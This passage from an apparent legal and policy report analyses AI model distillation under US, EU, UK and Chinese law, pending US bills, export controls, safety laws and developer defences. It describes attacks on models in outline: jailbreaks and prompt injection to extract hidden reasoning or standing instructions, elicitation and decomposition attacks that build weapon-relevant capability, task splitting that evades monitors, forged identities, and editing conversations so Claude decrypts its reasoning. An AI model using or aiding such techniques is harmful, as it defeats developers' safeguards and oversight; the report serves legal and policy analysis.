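The developer must also show that the distiller took the secret itself. In *Compulife*, the quotes came directly from the company's database, so collecting enough of them reproduced much of its content. Distillation differs because the student model never receives its teacher's weights. Tishler describes a theory in which the secret is everything the teacher has learned, which the developer offers only through controlled access. She thinks a court could well extend *Compulife* to adversarial distillation. Variant points out that no court has yet treated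 answers as a substitute for the secrets behind them.

A court that accepted the theory would have to decide how much of the secret the student model had acquired. The judges in *Compulife* inferred this from the company's falling sales. That inference might work against a rival that had taken customers from the teacher model's developer, but it would not work against someone with a private open model that had become moderately better at a few chemistry tasks.

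A model's hidden reasoning has a much better claim to secrecy than its ordinary answers, since developers deliberately withhold it from customers. Tricking a model into writing out its reasoning also looks less like studying a product. Courts have not settled the point. In a similar dispute, OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot company, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection, or deceptive instructions to the model, to extract trade secrets. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the case ended without resolving the main questions after another company, Doximity, bought Pathway. Variant lists another OpenEvidence suit, against Doximity, over the alleged use of false medical credentials to extract the chatbot's standing instructions.

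In a post for the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, the law professor Camilla Hrdy asks whether terms of service that ban reverse engineering could make it improper. Some courts have held that knowingly breaking a website's terms to get information is improper by definition. If that view prevailed, someone who had never accepted a developer's terms could still be liable for using hidden reasoning they bought from a seller they knew had broken those terms to get it.

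Someone who downloads a public dataset is in a better position, because they may have no reason to suspect that anyone obtained the answers improperly, and material posted on an open website usually stops being secret. Tishler raises the related case of a startup that builds on an open model and later learns that its makers had distilled it illicitly. She thinks it is unclear when the startup would have a duty to investigate.

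The Defend Trade Secrets Act can sometimes reach foreign companies' sales outside the US. On the day it turned down Rutstein's petition, the Supreme Court also declined to review a decision against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. Another federal appeals court had applied the Act to Hytera's sales outside the US because the company had marketed the products at American trade shows. A developer could cite that decision against a Chinese distiller that promotes its model in the US, but would still have to prove that the distiller took a secret.

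### Valid accounts, false accounts and bans

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds the access they have, and thereby obtains information. Violators can be prosecuted and, in some circumstances, sued. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a police officer had not broken the Act when he took money to search a licence-plate database that he was entitled to use at work. The Act does not cover someone who obtains information for an improper purpose if they are otherwise allowed to see it (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

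Under that ruling, a malicious individual, a university researcher and a rival that pays openly for its own account may all send requests and read the answers, even if they plan to train a model on those answers.

Under *Van Buren*, the issue is whether the person may enter that part of the computer at all, or in the Court's terms, whether the gate is up or down. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that the Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier counts as a gate. A developer might therefore argue that its terms of service closed the gate to anyone planning to train a competitor. A court would probably reject this argument because it would make access depend on the user's purpose, an approach *Van Buren* rejected.

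A jailbreak comes closer to unauthorized access because it gets past a technical barrier. But the Court's examples of forbidden areas were files, folders and databases, and someone who jailbreaks a model uses the same service through the same account. Hidden reasoning looks more like a forbidden area, since no customer has permission to see it. An elicitation attack avoids the problem because it needs no jailbreak.

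The Act is much more useful against someone whom the developer has already banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power logged in to Facebook accounts with passwords that users had willingly shared, and continued after Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit held that access after the letter was unauthorised despite the users' permission, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The same court said that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the Act. It later ruled in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting publicly available data is not unauthorised access, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts.

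A distiller who opens a new account under a false name after being banned therefore faces a real legal risk. Someone who uses a false name from the start is harder to classify, because the developer did grant access, though to a fictitious person. Anthropic might argue that by refusing to sell Claude in China, it denied permission to every company there, including those that used a proxy. It would have to prove who controlled the accounts and that those people knew they had no permission.

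A private plaintiff must also show at least $5,000 in loss. Variant reports that courts disagree about what counts. Some accept the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening the system. Others require harm to the computers themselves, and in those courts a developer could prove unauthorised access and still lose the case. The tort of trespass to chattels, or interference with someone's property, similarly requires the distiller to have impaired the servers. That may be hard to show when the requests were paid for, because they use capacity that the developer was trying to sell.

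### The four cases

The table applies the three doctrines to the four cases, with a separate row for a rival that comes back after a ban.

| Case | Copyright claim by the developer | Trade secret claim | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival with an open, paid account | Very weak | Weak | Probably no violation |
| Rival that returns under false names after a ban | Very weak | Plausible if it extracts hidden reasoning | Probable violation |
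| Malicious individual | Very weak | Very weak | Probably no violation |
| Person who downloads a dataset | Very weak, though human authors of text in it may have claims | Weak unless they had reason to know of improper collection | No access to the developer's computers |
| University researcher | Very weak | Very weak | Probably no violation |

The malicious individual is no more liable than the researcher under copyright, trade secret and computer-access law, because they do not copy anything the developer owns, uncover anything it has hidden, or enter any part of its computers that is closed to customers. Laws against making chemical weapons do apply to them, whether they learned how from a fine-tuned model or from a book.

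### The consistency argument

American developers defend their training on other people's writing as fair use. Critics say the developers cannot then complain when someone trains on their models' answers.

On 1 September 2026, the US Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI. The following week, the NSA and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, argues that the US government "can't have it both ways". Willems (2025) had already argued in *The Fair Use Paradox* that companies face the same problem, because the better they argue for fair use, the weaker their case against distillers becomes.

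Courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use: its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The Justice Department relied mainly on purpose and market effect. It argued that text is meant to inform or entertain readers, and that copying it to build a model serves a very different purpose. It also argued that training doesn't show the copied text to anyone, and that competition from a model's outputs counts against fair use only if they closely resemble the original work. Its example was Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked and later competed with him for readers.

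The department never mentioned distillation, but its reasoning applies fairly easily. A distiller also copies text to train a model, shows the copies to nobody, and produces a model that writes new answers. Variant accepts an important difference: a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot is a poor substitute for the books it trained on. Yet the department wanted courts to disregard such general competition. If a chatbot may draw readers away from the Times without reproducing its articles, it is hard to see why copyright law should stop a student model from drawing customers away from Claude without reproducing its answers. The publishers also have an advantage over Anthropic because people wrote their articles.

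Not every judge accepts the department's view. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Chhabria suggested that large numbers of AI-written books could harm the market for human-written ones enough to defeat fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2025), a court rejected the fair use defence of a startup that had trained a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries. The judge limited the ruling to AI that does not generate text, and it was on appeal when Variant wrote. Both cases would help a developer argue that distillation is unfair, but would also help the authors suing developers.

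Developers can reply better by pointing to the accused companies' alleged deception, such as DeepSeek's use of disguised third-party routers, described in the online law journal Just Security. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A court could likewise allow training on Claude's answers but punish the use of false accounts to get them. Judges disagree on this too. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that Judge Chhabria did not think Meta's use of pirated books settled the question of fair use.

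This reply does not help against a rival that opens an account in its own name and pays for everything, so developers need the contract. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes an attack by the intent to extract a model's abilities in violation of the provider's terms. But websites have terms too, and Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting its users' posts in breach of its user agreement. Anthropic answered that copyright law preempted Reddit's claims. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument and returned the case to state court, where Anthropic has raised it again. Companies that distill Anthropic's models could make the same argument if Anthropic sued them for breaching its terms.

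The safety argument does not depend on ownership. If a distilled model could help someone make a weapon, that is a reason to restrict it, and the government can consistently restrict dangerous models while holding that training is fair use. The same argument would be a reason to regulate malicious individuals, who are left out of the discussion of theft. However, it would apply equally to a dangerous model that a company had distilled from its own, and most of the accused companies' alleged distillation was for ordinary commercial skills. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) asks policymakers to find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict it.

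The consistency argument therefore works well against developers who call all unauthorised distillation theft, and less well against those who object to fraud or danger. Google is the most open to this argument, because it accused people of intellectual property theft while accepting that they might have used legitimate access.

### The EU, the UK and China

EU copyright law also requires human creativity. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright protects a text only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, which seems to exclude AI answers that no person shaped.

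The EU also protects databases that lack creativity. Under its 1996 Database Directive, someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of them. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that money spent creating data does not count. A model creates its answers, so its developer probably has no database right in them, however much it spent on the model. Someone who spends heavily on gathering existing transcripts from other people might have the right, and could enforce it against anyone who copied the collection.

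A European developer that has neither copyright nor a database right may still rely on its contract. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the airline had restricted the use of flight data from its website. The Court of Justice held that the Database Directive's protections for users did not limit those restrictions if the directive did not protect the data. Under the American preemption argument, by contrast, a lack of copyright can make a contractual ban harder to enforce.

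The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, like American law, allows people to study and test a product that is on public sale. National unfair-competition laws can be stricter. Germany's forbids a business from selling an imitation of a competitor's product if the business dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to make it. A rival that used false accounts could break that rule, but the malicious individual and the university researcher would not, because they sell nothing.

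The UK is the most favourable of these places for anyone claiming copyright in a model's text. Its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives 50 years of protection to a computer-generated work with no human author, and treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. It is unclear whether that person is the developer or the user. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge held that the images in a computer game belonged to its maker, not to the player whose actions produced them. The text might also fail the requirement of originality. In December 2024 the government proposed removing the protection for computer-generated works.

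If a British court ruled that the developer owned the copyright in a model's answers, terms that pass the developer's rights to customers would normally transfer that copyright too, even to a customer who was distilling the model. Anthropic's commercial terms might not transfer it to a distiller, because they pass rights only to customers who comply with the terms. A customer who trained a rival model on Claude's answers could then infringe Anthropic's copyright as well as breach the contract.

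The university researcher would have some protection. The 1988 Act lets someone with lawful access copy a work for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract cannot take that right away. A court would still have to decide whether fine-tuning counts as analysis, and the researcher could not freely share the copies.

Chinese courts have been willing to find human authorship in AI output. In 2019 a Shenzhen court held that copyright protected a financial article written by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, because Tencent's staff had chosen its data, templates and style. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen the prompts and settings. Under the 2023 decision, a distiller who carefully shaped each answer might own the answers, but the model's developer would not.

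China's unfair-competition law is a greater threat to distillers. The version in force since October 2025 forbids a business to obtain or use, through fraud or by evading technical protections, data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Chinese companies that used false accounts to distill Claude could therefore have broken this law, if a court accepted that Claude's answers were Anthropic's data. But Anthropic might struggle to show harm to competition in China, where it does not sell Claude.

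In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court applied unfair-competition law to a copied AI model. It ruled against the company behind the B612 camera app for using the structure and parameters of a model that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had built to turn photographs into cartoons. Matching parameters are strong evidence of copying, but a distilled model has its own parameters, so an American developer alleging distillation would have to prove its case from account records and the distilled model's behaviour.

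## Bills, export controls and AI safety laws

A law can bind people who never agreed to a contract, so it could reach people against whom a developer has no good legal claim. It might cover any transfer, meaning the use of one model's answers to train another, or it might cover only certain parties, such as Chinese companies or the largest American developers. Most of the American measures of 2026 define transfer but act only against foreigners who carry it out. The AI safety laws put duties on developers and contain very little about transfer.

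### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios sent NSTM-4, a memorandum on the adversarial distillation of American AI models, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Asia Times quotes him as writing that these entities use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection and use jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. His description, like Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation, does not cover a malicious individual with one paid account.

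The memorandum does not object to ordinary distillation, which it calls a "vital part" of a competitive AI industry, according to MeriTalk. IAPS notes that the memorandum also recognises distillation's role in building open models. But this gives nobody legal protection, because the memorandum prohibits nothing.

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments in the memorandum. The government will share information about the campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum names no company, as Defense One (2026) reported, and IAPS objected that it did not identify the legal powers the government would use. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)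 gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The officials may share intelligence, run joint exercises and help companies vet their staff. Both documents direct federal agencies and impose no legal duties on anyone who distils a model.

### What the bills define as an attack

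The main bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of the following:

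- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- violate terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train or improve another model.

Training that complies with the developer's terms, or that the developer has expressly authorised, is not an attack. An agency may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, their focus on particular skills, the coordinated use of several accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule.

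The definition has no minimum number of queries, and the new model need not be dangerous or compete with the old one. Breaking the provider's terms is enough by itself to count as an attack, so private contracts would determine much of what the law covers. If a hobbyist in Norway fine-tuned an open model for coursework, training it on Claude's answers without permission would be a model extraction attack, but training it on ChatGPT's probably would not.

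Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service vary between companies, change often and forbid conduct that poses little or no security risk. She would have the bill require intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. That would spare hobbyists and still cover the campaigns that prompted the bill. It would also exclude a foreign rival that opened an account honestly and trained a competing model. That may be acceptable, since a developer can at least sue a customer it can identify.

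The definition covers only attacks that train or improve a model. Decomposition attacks and model-written jailbreaks need no training, so they would not count even if one led to a working weapon.

It is less clear whether the bills cover people who buy or download other people's transcripts. The House text refers to "such querying", and a buyer has sent no queries. The Senate version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act or S. 5252, refers to "such extraction" instead. Under that wording, a government lawyer could more easily argue that a company extracts a model's capabilities by training on bought transcripts. The lawyer would still have to explain how someone who never accepted the developer's terms had violated them.

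Both bills protect only closed models with American owners. Copying a French company's closed model or Moonshot's open one would not count.

### Who could be punished, and how

Both bills apply only to foreign persons. They cover those based in, or controlled from, a "country of concern", which means China, Russia and any other arms-embargoed country that the government designates. They also cover any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, so the Norwegian hobbyist would be covered despite living in an allied country.

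The BLADE Act's exceptions use the term "United States person", which the Act defines as a citizen or permanent resident, an entity organised under American law, or anyone located in the United States. The House bill uses the same term but, as introduced, does not define it.

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act (S. 5252) | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an attack | In the bill | In the bill, nearly the same | Left to a standards agency |
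| Who is covered | Foreign persons | Foreign persons | No one is penalised |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Export blacklist | A committee votes on additions | Commerce must add identified entities | None reported |
| Financial sanctions | President may impose them | President must impose them, unless waived | None reported |

Both main bills would give the government 180 days after enactment to identify attackers and the resellers that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The blacklist in the table is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain American goods, software and technology.

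The House bill requires the committee to vote within 210 days of enactment, but only on entities that the government identifies through routine monitoring after it completes the first assessment. If that assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only 30 days of findings. Read literally, the bill would leave out every campaign that American companies have described so far, unless the campaign was still running. The Commerce Department could still list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers. The BLADE Act avoids the problem by requiring additions from both the first assessment and later ones.

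The sanctions come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze property and forbid transactions in response to a foreign threat. Someone who deliberately violates the sanctions by doing business with a sanctioned company can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Neither bill makes distillation itself a crime.

According to the Senate sponsors' announcement, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026), the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions. The bill's text goes further and requires the president to block the property of every person of concern identified in the assessments, including individuals, unless the president certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest.

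Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) prefers the House approach because a president who is free to decide whether to impose sanctions can offer to hold off if a company stops. It also acknowledges that past American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft were disappointing, which is the best reason for the Senate's approach. The waiver leaves the president some room to bargain but requires an explanation for inaction. But a mandatory rule is riskier when the definition is broad. A British university researcher who repeated the elicitation experiment on Claude without permission would fit the BLADE Act's terms, and if the assessment identified that researcher, only a waiver would prevent the sanctions.

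Maldonado therefore wants Congress to explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list of attackers, since the findings would probably rest on companies' own disclosures. Neither bill sets a standard of proof for the list or gives an accused company a chance to reply before publication. Just Security expects the assessments to improve the public evidence, including on how much each laboratory relies on distillation. That would be valuable, but the bills don't directly require it. They require an account of the attackers' methods and of the economic and security consequences, but not tests of whether the resulting models are dangerous.

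Maldonado also raises the problem that the government itself has a reason to train around a developer's safeguards. The Defense Department wants models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. She considers this training different from fraud when the government has bought or licensed the model, but wants Congress to make the distinction explicit.

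The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced in October 2026, is much milder. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* reports that it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Another bill before Congress would set a definition by statute, so the two definitions might not match.

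### Where the bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to IAPS, after changing the bill to move most of the work from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In June Huizenga filed the bill again as an amendment, apparently to that year's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment does not become part of a bill just by being filed, because the Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may debate. The BLADE Act went to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August, according to GovInfo's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). Its sponsors are two Republicans and two Democrats, including the committee's chair, Tim Scott.

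None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not passed will lapse. The defence bill is the most likely route to passage because Congress passes one every year. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to start again in the next Congress.

### Listing a company and controlling its access

The Commerce Department does not need a new law to put a company that distills another company's model on the Entity List. Listing restricts what others may send to the company, such as chips, equipment and software, but does not make a model's answers controlled goods. Export rules can cover technical information, but generally not what is already published, so they usually don't restrict sending an answer about ordinary chemistry or programming abroad. Selling computing power over the internet also long fell outside the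 rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, in the department's view, the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

Listing would still hurt, because American cloud providers, resellers of model access and model platforms would probably have to screen their dealings with listed laboratories and their affiliates, according to Just Security. But the laboratories accused of using false accounts were already breaking Anthropic's ban on serving China, and a licence requirement would add little because proxy services know how to evade that ban.

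Two of the accused companies were on the list before the accusations. The Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. No company appears to have been listed for distillation by early December 2026.

IAPS has also suggested sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which applies to significant theft of trade secrets. Since no court has decided whether distillation takes a trade secret, IAPS proposes that Congress declare the attackers to be connected with such theft. That would make the sanctions available, but Congress would be assuming that distillation takes a trade secret, and a court might well disagree.

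All these measures target named companies, so they become less effective once the student model spreads. According to an analysis of the Chinese industry cited by Just Security, capabilities taken by a few laboratories reach others through published techniques and open models. Full financial sanctions would go further than listing, and could create problems for American firms that have built products on Chinese open models. But sanctions under the emergency powers act cannot restrict trade in "informational materials", an exception that federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company sanctioned for distillation could argue that the exception also covers its downloadable weights.

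### The November rule on remote computing

The Commerce Department has since closed much of the gap in its treatment of computing power. Under an interim rule effective 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies, or those of other arms-embargoed countries, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100 chip rates 4,732, so the threshold is about

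$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{4{,}732} \approx 2{,}536$$

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that operators cannot avoid the H100 chip limit by splitting the chips between linked sites. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that chips already installed abroad can need authorisation if their use changes. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

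The rule can slow a company that wants to train a large model on the outputs it has collected, but it does not restrict collecting them. Its provisions on intermediaries come closest to regulating access to models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a licence is also required when someone uses the remote computing to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries. A proxy service that ran a large model for Chinese customers on rented foreign chips might therefore come under the rule. One that only forwarded requests to Claude would not be renting the chips, so the rule would be a poor fit.

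A malicious individual could fine-tune an open model on 5,000 answers using a single rented server, which is a tiny fraction of 2,536 chips.

The same rule formally ended the only American export control on model weights. That control dated from January 2025 and required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ computing operations on advanced chips. It applied even to models trained abroad by foreigners but exempted models with open weights, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the control (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

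Dropping the old control changed little for distillation, because a distiller never receives the teacher's weights. The control could have covered a very large closed student model, whatever it had learned from, but it exempted open models of any size. In May 2025 the department also warned foreign companies that they could be added to the Entity List for training models for Chinese firms if those models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That warning comes closer to the safety concern because it depends on what the finished model could do.

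### Whether safety laws cover harmless answers

AI safety laws focus on danger and do not exempt domestic developers. In principle, they could require a company to assess what a model without safeguards might learn from its own model's harmless answers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a listed type of incident. The listed types include a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

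In an elicitation attack, the dangerous chemistry help comes from the student model, while the protected model gives only ordinary help. The student is unlikely to be a frontier model. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, well under the threshold for a frontier model, and Kaunismaa and colleagues used much smaller models. A developer could therefore conclude that the law does not cover this risk. One could argue the opposite, because the law excludes harm caused in combination with other software only where the frontier model "did not materially contribute". But the law also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and a developer would say this covers most chemistry answers.

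SB 53 would still leave the choice of tests largely to a developer that lost this argument. The law requires the developer to explain how it assesses risk and to follow what it has published.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in computing. This would have covered a large rival but not someone running a cheap elicitation attack. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so the original clause is a poor guide to what developers must do.

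Illinois' SB 315 adds independent annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but that is little help if the framework never mentions training on harmless outputs. The draft federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act has the same weakness. It would also require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks and undergo audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

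None of the frameworks that Kaunismaa and colleagues examined explicitly covered the attack. The state laws rely heavily on such frameworks, so a company's legal duties mostly don't cover what its own framework leaves out.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more grounds to ask about elicitation attacks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from the use of their models. The preamble gives models "training other models" as an example, but mentions it alongside models that copy themselves, which suggests it means a model acting on its own. The act's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to assess chemical and biological risks in every case, and lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk. A European regulator could reasonably cite the code when asking a signatory about elicitation attacks. However,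 neither text names these attacks, and a company could answer that it had considered interactions with other models in a different way.

Another part of the act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, open models included, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template asks whether the developer generated synthetic data for training, in particular through distillation, and which models on the market produced it. If Moonshot trained a model on Claude's answers and offered it in Europe, the summary should name Claude. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summary gives the teacher model's developer something to check, but the student model's developer writes it, and a dishonest one could leave the teacher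 out.

### The four cases and the domestic gap

The table shows how the rules would apply to the four cases if both distillation bills passed as introduced and the protected model's developer forbade all training on its outputs.

| Case | H.R. 8283 and BLADE Act | Export controls | AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rival | Not covered | No control on the answers | Must disclose the teacher if it sells in the EU |
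| Chinese rival | Covered | Listing possible; large-scale foreign computing restricted | Same as an American rival |
| Malicious individual in the US | Not covered | No control on the answers | No duty on the individual |
| Person who downloads a dataset | Not covered in the US; unclear abroad | No control on the answers | Possible disclosure duty if they market a model |
| University researcher | Not covered in the US; covered abroad without permission | No control on the answers | EU act exempts models made only for research |

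One objection to the BLADE Act is that where someone lives matters more than what they do. An American company can distill Claude and face only a contract claim from Anthropic. A foreign company could use the same gap through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, which is a United States person under the Act even if its parent is in Beijing. The government could still act against the parent, but would have to show that the parent took part.

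Sanctions and export blacklists exist for people whom American courts cannot easily reach. If an American rival distills a developer's model for commercial use, the developer can sue, obtain documents from the rival and collect damages, at least if a court enforces its terms of service. There is therefore little reason to add emergency sanctions to a commercial distillation dispute between two American companies.

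That answer is much weaker for malicious individuals, because contract claims do not deter them. Federal law already makes it a crime for Americans and foreigners alike to develop or produce a chemical weapon, or to attempt to. None of these measures addresses the earlier stage, when someone has collected harmless answers and trained a model but has not yet tried to make anything. A prosecutor could use the model as evidence of an attempt, but would first need a reason to look for it.

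Extending the bills to Americans would be a bad way to close this gap, because the definition doesn't take danger into account. Every student who trained a small model on Claude's answers without permission would become an attacker under federal law, and someone planning a poisoning would be one of thousands of people the law covered. A rule aimed at the danger could instead apply to anyone, of any nationality, who trains a model intending it to help with a weapon, whether the training data came from Claude, an open model or a library. It would require proof of intent, which a few thousand harmless questions do not provide.

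## How developers try to stop transfer, and what it costs researchers

The law gives nobody much reason to examine a model trained at home until the person who trained it starts making a weapon, so any earlier obstacle has to come from the developer that sells the answers. Developers added many defences in 2026, mostly against companies that collect millions of answers. The table gives estimates of how much each defence could help against smaller attacks.

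| Defence | Elicitation attack | Decomposition attack |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identity | Little, if the attacker uses one real account | Makes it harder to spread the pieces over many accounts |
| Detecting coordinated accounts | Little, because one account is enough | Some, if the accounts share addresses or payment details |
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Little, because ordinary answers are enough | Little, for the same reason |
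| Limiting sensitive subjects to vetted users | Substantial, if it covers the harmless questions too | Substantial, if it covers the harmless-looking pieces |
| Marking answers | Only if someone later obtains the student model | None, because there is no student model |
| Altering answers to suspects | Only if the developer suspects the attacker | Only if the developer suspects the attacker |

### Checking customers

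After the campaigns it reported in February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It said people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a trade in getting around such checks. Suppliers register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers for verification codes and forge identity documents. If a provider insists on seeing a real person, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the check. Chinese customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use free sign-up credits and sell logs of their customers' requests and the answers to companies that train models. The customers include students, professors and programmers, so the trade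 would probably survive even if no laboratory bought the logs.

Uren thinks the US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government lifted at the end of June, would probably have stopped Chinese distillation. But they would have done so only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

Identity checks could help more against someone who splits a harmful task across several accounts than against someone planning an elicitation attack. Sun and colleagues showed that a monitor cannot reliably stop task splitting unless it can tell which accounts belong to the same person. An elicitation attacker needs only one account and can pass an identity check honestly. The developer would have to ask why the customer wants the answers, and the customer could lie.

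### Detecting coordinated accounts

The three agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September also listed signs for providers to look for, including accounts that log in from several addresses, run nonstop, or reach their maximum usage as soon as they are opened (Paganini, 2026, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). Anthropic uses similar signs and sometimes bans the accounts within two hours of a campaign's start, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

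The content of the requests is a less reliable sign of distillation. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists the main ways of collecting training data. Distillers ask a model to show its reasoning on a hard problem, to criticise and improve a draft chain of reasoning, or to explain how it graded another model's answer. Some also train a separate program to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, then adjust the student until the program can't. People also use all of these methods for harmless reasons, and the Forum calls this overlap a significant technical challenge for detection.

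An elicitation attack looks even more ordinary, since 5,000 answers collected over a month come to about 170 a day. A threshold low enough to catch that attacker would also catch many busy customers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Customers who build software on Claude receive its hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which their software sends back with the next request so that Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some customers got around the encryption by editing the conversation before the block, which could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

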